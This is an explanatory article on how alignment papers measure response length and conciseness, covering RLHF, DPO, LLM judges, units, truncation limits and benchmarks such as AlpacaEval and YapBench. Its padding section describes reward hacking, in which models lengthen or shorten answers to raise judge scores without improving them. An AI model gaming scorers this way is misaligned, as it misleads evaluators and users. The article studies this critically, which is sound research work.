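# How alignment papers measure the length and conciseness of responses, and why the numbers often cannot be compared

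## Why do alignment researchers measure how long a response is?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. After its first stage of training, on a very large collection of web pages and books, it makes a poor assistant, partly because it rambles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, a large model after only the first stage wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

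Developers therefore train the model further, partly through preference learning, in which someone compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one. This method is central to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one or spelling out rules for it. A well-known side effect is that models often write more afterward, and it can be hard to tell whether the extra text makes the answers any better. So alignment papers report the length of responses, mostly to find out how much of an apparent improvement comes from length alone.

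Length also matters for practical reasons. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) points out that users have to read the unnecessary text, that generating it takes electricity, and that commercial providers typically charge by the token.

### How preferences train a model

Take a question with a short answer: in which year did the Berlin Wall fall? One response is "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989." It has 6 words and 29 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, and it leaves out nothing that the question asked for. Here is another:

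> Great question! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The wall had divided the city for many years, and its fall was an important moment in history. I hope this helps!

This one runs to 30 words and 159 characters. It contains the short answer whole, and the other 24 words are padding.

The classic training pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. The resulting SFT model is the natural baseline for measuring how later training changes response length.

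The SFT model then writes two responses to each of many requests, and a labeler marks the better one. A preference pair records the request $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ (w for "winner") and the rejected response $y_l$, but not the labeler's reason. A labeler who preferred the padded Berlin answer because it was friendly therefore produces the same data as one who preferred it because they assumed that long answers are thorough.

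From these pairs developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ instead of text. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into the probability that a labeler prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

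The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the padded answer scores 2 and the short one 1, the predicted chance that a labeler picks the padded answer is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, and scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The quantity it maximizes is

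$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. The penalty exists because a reward model's scores are reliable only on text that resembles its training data.

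Running all this is laborious, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began with a known result: the model that maximizes the objective above is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with each response's probability reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s(y) + (\text{a term that depends only on } x), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

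Here $\pi$ is the trained model, and $s(y)$ is the shift in a response's log-probability between the frozen copy and that model. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, so the leftover term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model still in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi$, yields the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

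$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The model in training assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the preferred response, and the frozen copy assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$. The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, $s(y_w)$, is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, and $s(y_l)$ is the same quantity for the rejected one. As in the objective above, $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. Training lowers the loss by increasing $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$.

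At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so both shifts are zero and every pair has a loss of $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose the labeler preferred the padded Berlin answer and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training raises the padded answer's log-probability by 10 and lowers the short answer's by 1, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.1$ and the loss for this pair drops to about 0.29.

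Response length affects the DPO formula even though the formula has no symbol for it. In practice, the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, as Lambert notes, so a padded answer contributes more terms than a short one. Some variants of DPO replace the sum with an average.

### Judges and win rates

Researchers then have to grade the trained model, but open-ended requests have no answer key, so they usually compare responses again. They take a set of prompts, get one response to each from the new model and one from a baseline model, and ask a rater which is better. Human raters are slow and expensive, so the rater is very often another language model, called an LLM judge. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the new model's response. If it picks that response on 280 of 500 prompts, the win rate is 56%. A win rate of 50% means the two models are tied.

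Lambert reprints the judge's instructions from MT-Bench, an early and influential test of this kind. The judge gets a question and two answers, and must choose the better answer or declare a tie. One instruction is "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." But the instructions also list depth and level of detail among the merits to consider, and a longer answer has more room for both.

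Asking judges to ignore length may not be enough. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian and had four LLM judges compare the summaries two at a time. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, though winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. This may not be a bias, since a longer summary may contain more information. The researchers therefore held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Asking the models for that length did not work well (one model hit the target range on 7% of its first drafts), so the researchers used a word counter and sent drafts back until they fit. The longer summary's share of wins then fell to about 57%.

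The budget changed the content of the summaries as well as their length, so the drop does not cleanly measure bias, and the experiment did not test whether human readers would have agreed with the judges. Still, a good part of the apparent preference between summaries seems to have been about word count, or something that goes along with it. The order of the summaries also mattered. Even with lengths under control, when judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Careful studies therefore run each comparison in both orders.

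### The worry about padding

Length exploitation is a gain in measured preference that comes from writing longer answers rather than better ones. For example, if a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model that matches the baseline in both quality and length would have a win rate of 50%. If the model were then trained to pad every answer, with no other change, its win rate would rise to 60%. A paper would report a ten-point gain, but users would get longer answers that are no better.

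Training is quite likely to teach a model to pad its responses, because padding is easy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey the ways models score well without doing what the task intended. They call the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common of these. They hypothesize that simple features such as length are preserved best because a reward model has to combine accuracy, relevance, tone and much else into one number. Conciseness is much harder to capture, since it depends on what the particular question needed. Optimization then increases whichever feature most easily raises the score. Consistent with this explanation, an earlier paper by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), *A Long Way to Go*, reproduced most of the measured gains of RLHF with a reward based only on length.

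The problem is harder to see when similar models label the training data and judge the results. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and related methods now use preferences from a strong language model instead of from people, and some of these models have a known length bias, meaning they favor longer responses more than quality warrants. If one such model labels the training pairs and another computes the win rate, the trained model learns to write longer responses and the evaluation then rewards them.

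Long answers can still be good. Lambert describes Starling Beta, a 2024 model whose responses grew longer during preference training. It also climbed ten places in Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and Lambert thinks the added length actually helped the people rating it. Models that work through a problem step by step before answering also tend to do better when they write more.

Scorers can also be biased toward short responses. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the LLM judges favored longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward verbosity, penalize it and sometimes rank a concise wrong answer above a correct one. A model scored this way could raise its score by leaving things out.

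### Four things that papers call "length"

Papers discuss all of this as a matter of "length", and the word covers at least four different quantities.

- How much a model writes. For the padded Berlin answer this is 30 words, or 159 characters. Anyone can count it, given a unit.
- How much of the text is unnecessary, which is what "verbosity" ought to mean. Counting is not enough here, because somebody first has to decide what would have sufficed. Borisov and colleagues wrote a minimal sufficient answer for each of 304 prompts and counted the characters that models produced beyond it. With the short Berlin answer as the yardstick, the padded one has 130 characters too many. (A stricter editor would accept "1989" alone, and the excess would grow to 155.)
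- How strongly a judge favors length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) computes this from pairs with a known correct choice: the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is the longer one, minus its accuracy when the correct answer is the shorter one. A judge with 90% on the former and 70% on the latter has a bias of +20 points, and a negative number would mean a taste for short answers. The number describes the judge. It does not describe any model that the judge might later grade.
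- How a training objective treats length. This is a property of a formula, such as the sum over tokens in DPO. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, for instance, subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every token.

Response length, verbosity, a judge's preference for concise answers, and a length penalty in training are different things, and a measurement of one is not evidence about another without an argument connecting them. We can't tell from an average length of 159 characters whether a model is verbose unless we know the prompts, because 159 characters is far too long for the year the Berlin Wall fell and far too short for an account of why it fell. Claude Sonnet 4 prefers concise answers when it acts as a judge, but we can't infer from this how long its own answers are. A length penalty in the training objective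 doesn't guarantee short answers either. Park and colleagues found that their penalized models still wrote slightly longer answers than the SFT model.

If a model's answers get longer during training and its win rate rises, the model may be exploiting a preference for length, or it may have learned to include things its users needed. To show that it is exploiting length, researchers have to compare the added text with what the prompts called for, and then check separately that the judge was rewarding the text that went beyond that.

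## What is counted when a paper reports an average length?

Most papers report length as a single number for each model, in a table column headed "Length". Many of these numbers come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists the baseline's length as 2049 but gives no unit. The average answer would fill most of a page if the unit is characters, or about three pages if it is tokens.

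The reported length also depends on which parts of the output the researchers counted, where they cut off very long answers, whether they used the mean or the median, and which prompts they used. Two papers can make all of these choices sensibly and still report lengths that shouldn't be compared.

### Characters, words and tokens

Character counts, which Borisov and colleagues used, are the easiest to reproduce, since any two programs will give almost exactly the same number. Word counts are easier to picture, but programs differ in how they count words in code, web addresses or hyphenated phrases. Users usually pay by the token, but the number of tokens in a text depends on which tokenizer is used.

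A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. It is built from a large sample of text by merging sequences of characters that often occur together, so a common English word is usually one token and the name of a rare drug several. Tokenizers built from different samples or with different vocabulary sizes split the same text differently. If a developer replaces the tokenizer between two versions of a model, the token count of identical text can change, so a rise in average tokens doesn't necessarily mean longer answers.

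*MedAlign* (2023), a test of how well models follow clinicians' instructions about medical records, gives a sense of the size of the effect. The researchers stopped every model at 256 tokens by that model's own tokenizer, then recounted all the answers with GPT-4's. In the recount, the longest answer from a model called MPT-7B-Instruct came to 298 tokens, at least 16% more than by its own tokenizer. The longest answers from two sizes of Vicuña, another open model, came to 236 and 251. If those answers also ran into the limit, as seems likely, the same 256-token limit allowed one model about a quarter more text than another. (These are single extreme answers, and medical text is full of rare terms, so average differences may well be smaller.)

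Researchers can make token counts comparable within a paper by running one tokenizer over every model's output. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) does this, using the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B tokenizer for all experiments. Its counts still cannot be compared with those in a paper that used another tokenizer.

The same tokenizer can split an answer in two ways, because neighboring text affects the split at the edges, but this hardly changes an average length. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports such mismatches between answers inside a judge's prompt and the same answers in training. The first and last several tokens did not line up, though in most cases more than 95% of the tokens did.

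The differences can be much larger between languages, and counting characters does not remove them. The short answer from the previous section, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989.", has 29 characters. A Chinese version, 柏林墙于1989年倒塌。, has 12. A program that counts words by looking for spaces finds six in the English sentence and one in the Chinese. In the standard UTF-8 encoding, the two sentences are almost the same size, at 29 and 28 bytes. Many tokenizers build tokens from bytes, and a language that was rare in the developers' sample tends to need more tokens for the same content. An average over prompts in several languages therefore partly measures the mix of languages.

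A common rule of thumb for English is four characters per token. The figures in *PIKA* (2025), a paper about a synthetic training dataset, roughly agree with it. The responses that a reward model preferred average 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, and the paper gives the length as approximately 1,300 tokens, or 3.8 to 4.1 characters per token. The following conversions of the AlpacaEval baseline's 2,049 assume four characters per token and about 5.5 characters per word, counting the space.

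| If the unit is | Characters | Tokens | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| characters | 2,049 | about 510 | about 370 |
| tokens | about 8,200 | 2,049 | about 1,490 |

### Which unit does AlpacaEval use?

When a paper reports an average length from AlpacaEval, the unit is almost certainly characters. AlpacaEval's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, includes a measure of how often a judge prefers the longer output, and it treats one output as significantly longer when the difference exceeds 30 characters.

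Reading the figure as tokens also leads to implausible results. The README gives a limit of 2,000 tokens per response, which an average can't exceed (though the newer baseline may have had a higher limit). *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that most responses in the AlpacaEval dataset have 1,000 words or fewer, which makes an average of nearly 1,500 words hard to believe.

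Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 mostly technical prompts, provides another check because its results include two of the same older versions of GPT-4. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) labels its length column as tokens and lists 423 for the March 2023 version and 354 for the June version. For AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues list 1371 and 1140. If those were tokens, both models would have written more than three times as much for AlpacaEval's generally simpler requests. If they are characters, the AlpacaEval answers come to about 340 and 285 tokens, a fifth shorter than the Arena-Hard ones.

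Some papers state the unit. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) finds that one model writes around 200 characters more than another on AlpacaEval, or about 35 words. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) reports that a model's answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters, or about 340 words. A reader who mistook these figures for tokens would overestimate both differences about fourfold.

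Other papers leave the unit out, which does the most harm when a table covers two benchmarks. *AlphaPO* (2025) and *ConfPO* (2025), both about preference training methods, each print one "Length" column for AlpacaEval and another for Arena-Hard. In the AlphaPO table, a Mistral model trained with DPO has a length of 2034 on AlpacaEval and 667 on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval figure is in characters, but the Arena-Hard figure is evidently in tokens. 2,034 characters are about 510 tokens, so by that estimate the model writes about a quarter less on AlpacaEval, even though the number printed there is three times as large.

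The missing unit matters less when a paper only compares lengths within one column, as long as every row uses the same unit. *REInstruct* (2024) lists average lengths on AlpacaEval for six models, from 991 to 1364, again with no unit. Its own model averages 1096, and *REInstruct* argues that its result is still valid because the answers are not unreasonably longer than those of other models.

### Reasoning, formatting and end markers

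Many recent models reason before they answer, and the user often never sees this reasoning. A count of visible text leaves it out, while a count based on the provider's bill usually includes it, so one count can rise while the other falls.

*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) gives median response lengths in characters for models answering multiple-choice questions at several settings of reasoning effort. In one scenario, the median for GPT-5's first responses fell from 385 characters at the minimal setting to 184 at the high one. A higher setting lets the model reason for longer before it responds, so a count of everything it generated would probably have risen. The median for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, rose from 298 characters to 393, so the length of a model's visible response is not a reliable guide to the length of its hidden reasoning.

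Comparing a model that reasons out of sight with one that does not is harder still. In the same scenario, GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning setting, had a median of 1,432 characters. Some of that text may be the kind of working-out that GPT-5 does before it answers. GPT-5's visible answers are shorter, but these figures don't show which model generated less text overall.

*Beyond Model Scaling* reports the average token length "per completed thinking" as an indication of how verbose or concise the output is. If the count includes the reasoning, as that phrase suggests, a model could lower the number by thinking less, without making its final answers any less padded.

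Formatting has a smaller effect. In Markdown, the usual markup for chatbot output, putting 1989 in bold in the Berlin answer adds four asterisks, so the answer grows from 29 characters to 33 but still has six words. Indenting code also adds characters without adding words. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, separated formatting from length when it adjusted the site's ranking for style, using one variable for answer length in tokens and three for the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items.

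Blank space at the start or end of an answer can also count toward its length, though AlpacaEval's software removes it by default. Models also generate a special token to mark the end of an answer. Counting it adds one token per response, which is negligible for a 500-token answer but nearly 3% of a 38-token summary.

### Answers that run into the limit

Researchers nearly always set a maximum number of tokens per answer, and the model stops there even if it is mid-sentence. AlpacaFarm, the simulator that AlpacaEval grew out of, limited answers to 300 tokens. AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000 and also regenerated the baseline's answers, and its README warns that AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval results are not comparable.

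Papers that use AlpacaEval have since set their own limits. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) used 1,024 tokens, and *RainbowPO* (2024) used 4,096. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* used 4,096 for AlpacaEval, 2,048 for Arena-Hard and 1,024 for MT-Bench.

A token limit can determine which of two models has the longer average response. Suppose model A answers each of ten prompts in 500 tokens, while model B answers nine of them in 400 tokens and repeats itself on the tenth until it reaches the limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, B averages 462 tokens, which is less than A. With a limit of 4,096, B averages 770, which is much more. Excluding unfinished responses would lower B's average to 400 under either limit, but it would also remove the one response that was far too long.

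In *MedAlign*, at least a quarter of the answers from one GPT-4 setup reached the 256-token limit, since both the 75th percentile and the maximum are exactly 256 tokens. We therefore don't know how long its answers would have been on average without the limit. The clinicians who wrote the reference answers had no such limit, and their longest answer has 1,148 tokens. Readers could not have seen the effect of the limit from an average alone, but *MedAlign* reports percentiles.

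Answers that fail to stop may also explain a discrepancy in average lengths on Arena-Hard. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* remeasured models that another team had trained and released. For models that started from Llama-3-Instruct, the new averages are within 16 tokens of the published ones. For models that started from a more lightly trained version of Llama 3, many are far off. The model trained with DPO went from 563 tokens to 921, and the one trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages over tokens, went from 704 to 796. SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in the first measurement but shorter in the second.

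The starting model's average rose even more, from 437 tokens to 1,254, which could happen if about half of its answers ran to the 2,048-token limit. The cause is unclear, but it could be a small difference in setup, such as how the software recognizes the end of an answer.

Whether the starting model's responses average 1,254 or 437 tokens matters for the paper's conclusion. With this starting model, responses from the researchers' own method averaged 1,157 tokens. They conclude that the method's higher win rate does not come from verbosity, because its answers are no longer than those of the starting model or the other methods. That is true of the starting model if its average is 1,254 tokens, but if it is 437, the method's answers are more than two and a half times as long. The claim about the other methods doesn't fit the researchers' own table, in which seven of the eleven had shorter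 average responses.

### Mean or median

Most answers are of moderate length, but a few very long ones pull the mean above the median. Park and colleagues report both in tokens for two well-known preference datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of short summaries of Reddit posts. The percentages show how much longer the preferred responses are than the rejected ones.

| Dataset | Preferred, mean | Rejected, mean | Gap | Preferred, median | Rejected, median | Gap |
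|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 79.6 | 75.7 | 5% | 57 | 51 | 12% |
| Summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 8% | 36 | 34 | 6% |

The summary dataset leans more toward long responses when compared by means, but the dialogue dataset does when compared by medians. The mean is the right statistic for estimating costs, because a few very long answers can add a lot to the total, while the median is closer to what a typical user sees. Papers on length exploitation usually report only the mean, so readers can't tell whether a model now pads every answer or occasionally fails to stop.

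In one setting, *ConfPO* reports an average length of 3000 on AlpacaEval for the model trained with Park and colleagues' length penalty, against 1732 for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, the penalized model has the shorter average, at 527 against 563. The penalty may have made answers to AlpacaEval's prompts longer, a small share of answers may have run on for thousands of characters, or the suspiciously round 3000 may be a mistake. A median would help to distinguish these explanations.

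### The prompts

Length also depends heavily on the request. In the two datasets in Park and colleagues' table, a 60-token response would be below average for the dialogues and well above average for the summaries. The AlpacaEval baseline's answers, at roughly 510 tokens, are more than six times as long as the average preferred dialogue response and 13 times as long as the average preferred summary.

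Papers that name the same benchmark may not use the same prompts. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), which measures how well models obey word limits, uses 802 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts because the other three already ask for a particular length. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* says that AlpacaEval has 841 prompts. Dropping three prompts will hardly change an average, but adding 36 might, if the figure of 841 is correct.

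Which of two training methods produces longer responses can depend on the benchmark. In the *AlphaPO* results for Mistral, the SimPO model's responses are 15% longer than the DPO model's on AlpacaEval (2330 against 2034) but 17% shorter on Arena-Hard (551 against 667). Both lengths in each comparison use the same unit, so a mix-up between characters and tokens can't explain the reversal. With Llama 3, the SimPO model's responses are shorter on both benchmarks.

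## What is a response's length compared with?

Length depends so much on the prompts that an average alone rarely tells us whether a model writes too much. Researchers usually compare the average with another length, and their choice determines what the comparison can show. Suppose a trained model averages 300 tokens per answer on some set of prompts. Here are five ways to describe that average, using invented but plausible numbers.

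| Compared with | Average there | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model | 200 | 50% longer | Did preference training lengthen the answers? |
| A model trained with a rival method | 400 | 25% shorter | Which method gives shorter answers? |
| The preferred answers in the training data | 150 | 2 times as long | Has the model gone beyond the examples it learned from? |
| The baseline model's answers in the evaluation | 500 | 0.6 times as long | Which answer is usually the longer one when the judge compares them? |
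| Minimal sufficient answers | 100 | 200 tokens of excess | How much of the text was unnecessary? |

All five results are true of the same model, and a paper that reported only the second or fourth would make it look concise.

Comparing a trained model with its starting model is the most direct way to see what training did. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, doubled the average response of the open model Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the paper's own method, the average was 1,178 and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the gain didn't require longer answers. But a model that starts out verbose and stays that way also shows no growth, so this comparison doesn't show whether 1,171 tokens was a sensible length.

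A comparison with a rival method is even weaker evidence about padding. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the new method's answers are 7.8% to 37.9% shorter than those of ordinary DPO. If DPO had doubled the length of the starting model's answers, the largest of these cuts would still leave the new method's answers 24% longer than the starting model's. The two comparisons can also give opposite results. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, the new method's answers on Arena-Hard were shorter than the starting model's but longer than the DPO model's.

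Park and colleagues compared the length of their DPO models' answers with the length of answers in the preference datasets used for training. The models' answers were about twice as long on average, even though the preferred answers in the datasets were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The models had therefore exaggerated a small difference rather than just learning the typical length of a preferred answer. This is some evidence of length exploitation, but it doesn't show that the extra text was useless.

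Comparing the length of a model's responses with the length of the preferred answers in its training data requires similar prompts in both. In one of the training sets used in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, the preferred answers average 269 tokens. The new method's responses on Arena-Hard average 1,157 tokens, 4.3 times as long, but much of that difference could come from Arena-Hard's technical prompts, which may call for longer answers.

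### Ratios and how to average them

A percentage difference in length also depends on which length is the denominator. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) plots a judge's choices against the difference between two answers' lengths, as a percentage of the second answer's length. For answers of 150 and 100 words, the difference is +50% when the longer one comes first and −33% when it comes second.

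The result also depends on how the ratios are averaged. Suppose a model writes 100 and 1,000 tokens on two prompts whose reference answers have 50 and 1,000. The ratios are 2 and 1, so their mean is 1.5, which suggests that the model writes 50% too much. The ratio of the mean lengths is 550 to 525, or about 1.05, which suggests an excess of only 5%. The mean of the ratios gives every prompt the same weight, so doubling a very short answer counts as much as doubling an essay. The ratio of the means depends on the total amount of text, so prompts with long answers dominate it. Either can be reasonable, but a paper that reports "the average ratio" should specify which one it uses.

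The choice of comparison can reverse a ranking. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 1,024 questions from each of five datasets and compared the models' answers with the datasets' own (the targets), which were mostly written by people. The table shows the average lengths in tokens for two of the models, with the ratio to the target in brackets. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

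| Dataset | Target | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 68.3 | 150.4 (2.2) | 176.3 (2.6) |
| GooAQ | 27.4 | 161.8 (5.9) | 219.3 (8.0) |
| MS MARCO | 22.8 | 139.4 (6.1) | 169.3 (7.4) |
| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 37.1 (5.2) | 36.9 (5.2) |
| TweetQA | 4.0 | 111.6 (27.9) | 71.9 (18.0) |
| Mean of the ratios | | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Ratio of the means | | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Mistral is the more verbose model by the mean of the ratios and the less verbose one by the ratio of the means. The reversal comes almost entirely from TweetQA, where the target answers are only four tokens long. (The ratios are approximate, since each model has its own tokenizer but the paper lists only one target length per dataset.)

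Poddar and colleagues sort their models into classes by the ratio of average lengths, but later in the paper they seem to switch to an "average ratio" of generated to target length. They fine-tuned a small model, Phi-3-mini, on human-written answers, hoping it would learn to be brief. Instead, the average ratio rose by a factor of 1.24 on Dolly and 1.26 on GooAQ, and they conclude that fine-tuning slightly lengthened the responses.

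If they averaged the ratios of individual questions, as the wording suggests, that conclusion doesn't follow. For the two earlier prompts, with references of 50 and 1,000 tokens, suppose the model's answers change from 100 and 1,000 tokens to 150 and 900. The mean ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.95, a factor of 1.3, but the average answer gets shorter, from 550 tokens to 525.

### YapBench

Ratios behave badly when the reference answer is very short, as TweetQA shows. Borisov and colleagues avoid this in YapBench, their benchmark of January 2026, by subtracting instead of dividing. Its 304 English prompts fall into three categories:

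- 60 inputs with little or no content, such as a row of dots or the single word "help", for which a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgment is enough.
- 126 factual questions with one short answer, such as who wrote *1984*.
- 118 coding tasks that take one line, such as a command to count the lines in a file.

Each prompt $i$ has a baseline answer, meant to be the shortest one that is still correct, clear and sufficient. If the baseline has $B_i$ characters and the model's visible response has $L_i$, then

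$$\text{YapScore}_i = \max(0,\; L_i - B_i)$$

A model's YapIndex is the unweighted average of its median scores in the three categories, and lower is better. Hidden reasoning and Markdown symbols don't count.

They tested 76 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest YapIndex at 22.7 characters (about four words). GLM-4.5 had the highest at 1,427 characters (roughly 260 words), though with a wide margin of error (±487). A model in the middle of the ranking wrote about 270 characters (some 50 words) too many. Newer models tended to be slightly more verbose, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21). The ranking covers only models available by the end of 2025.

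Models with similar scores on the overall index can differ widely within categories. GPT-5 scored 100.7 overall and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 98. On factual questions, GPT-5 had a median excess of 8.5 characters, the lowest of any model, while Grok had 263. On inputs with little content, GPT-5's median excess was 272.5 characters and Grok's was 27.

That near-tie depends on the equal weights. If we weight the three medians by the number of prompts instead, GPT-5 drops to about 65 and Grok rises to about 116. Equal weights are defensible, but they give a third of the weight to rows of dots, which probably make up less than a third of users' messages.

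Because the score cannot go below zero, YapBench does not penalize answers that are too short. It also does not check correctness, so an empty reply gets a perfect score on every prompt. If the baseline for the capital of Australia is "Canberra", the wrong answer "Sydney" also gets a perfect score because it is two characters shorter. Borisov and colleagues argue that nearly any chatbot can answer questions this easy. That is probably right for the models they tested, but it would not be safe to assume if a developer trained a model to lower its YapScore.

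For typical models, though, the median obscures more than the floor does. Flooring barely affects a category's median unless about half the responses are shorter than their baselines, whereas GPT-5's median of 8.5 would stay the same even if nearly half of its factual answers ran to thousands of characters. A companion measure, YapTax, reflects such answers because it uses a mean. It gives the dollar cost of the excess tokens per 1,000 prompts. The floor does affect this mean, because it prevents replies that are too short from offsetting those that are too long.

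### Who decides what is sufficient?

The researchers wrote the baselines themselves and shortened them in internal review. When they kept disagreeing about what was sufficient, they rewrote or removed the prompt. This makes the benchmark easier to reproduce, but the agreement comes partly from leaving out the hard cases.

Choosing a baseline takes some judgment even in easy cases. The paper twice uses the freezing point of water in Celsius as an example, once with the baseline "0°C" and once with "0". The response "0°C" has no excess in the first case and a few characters in the second. This difference is trivial for a model that writes hundreds of unnecessary characters, but it could matter among the best models, since the lowest median excess on coding tasks is only 1.5 characters.

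The problem is much worse with open-ended prompts. If someone asks why the Berlin Wall fell, one sentence might be enough for a child, while a history student might need two pages. Poddar and colleagues left opinion questions out of their study because the minimal length of an answer is hard to determine.

A low YapIndex therefore doesn't show that a model writes concise essays or gives concise advice. GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each behave very differently even across two kinds of trivial prompt, so I doubt that scores on such prompts predict much about harder ones.

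### Measuring unnecessary text without a reference answer

Another approach is to estimate how much of the response itself could be cut. Poddar and colleagues did this by hand, labeling each part of 500 responses by its function. On average, about 42% of a response was the core answer, 21% was additional helpful information, 18% was irrelevant and 11.5% was explanation. Most of the rest was politeness and other conversational text. The excess is 58% if only the core answer is necessary, but about 25% if helpful information and explanations are worth keeping. Labeling by hand is slow, and GPT-4o did it poorly when the researchers tried to automate the task.

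Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, have a language model compress each answer instead. The model paraphrases the answer in a summary, picks out its most relevant sentences, and deletes every word it can without changing the meaning. A further prompt asks whether each version has kept the meaning and all the names and dates. As the paper defines its terms, the formula simplifies to

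$$\text{ConCISE} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{|AS|}{|A|} + \frac{|ES|}{|A|} + \frac{|RW|}{|A|}\right)$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of words in the answer, and $|AS|$, $|ES|$ and $|RW|$ are how many words the summary, the selection of sentences and the deletions each save. If they shorten a 100-word answer to 20, 30 and 40 words, they save 80, 70 and 60 words, and the score is 0.7.

A higher score should then mean a more verbose answer, but the scores correlate positively with human ratings on which 5 means "very concise". This correlation would make sense if the three terms were the lengths of the compressed versions, in which case the same answer would score 0.3. Anyone who wants to use the metric has to find out which version the researchers computed.

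The correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, depending on the model that did the compressing. When people judged which of two answers was more concise, ConCISE agreed with them 90% to 94% of the time. The researchers had made the verbose answers by telling GPT-4o to add filler and make the text "notably longer", so choosing the answer with fewer words might have done as well. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

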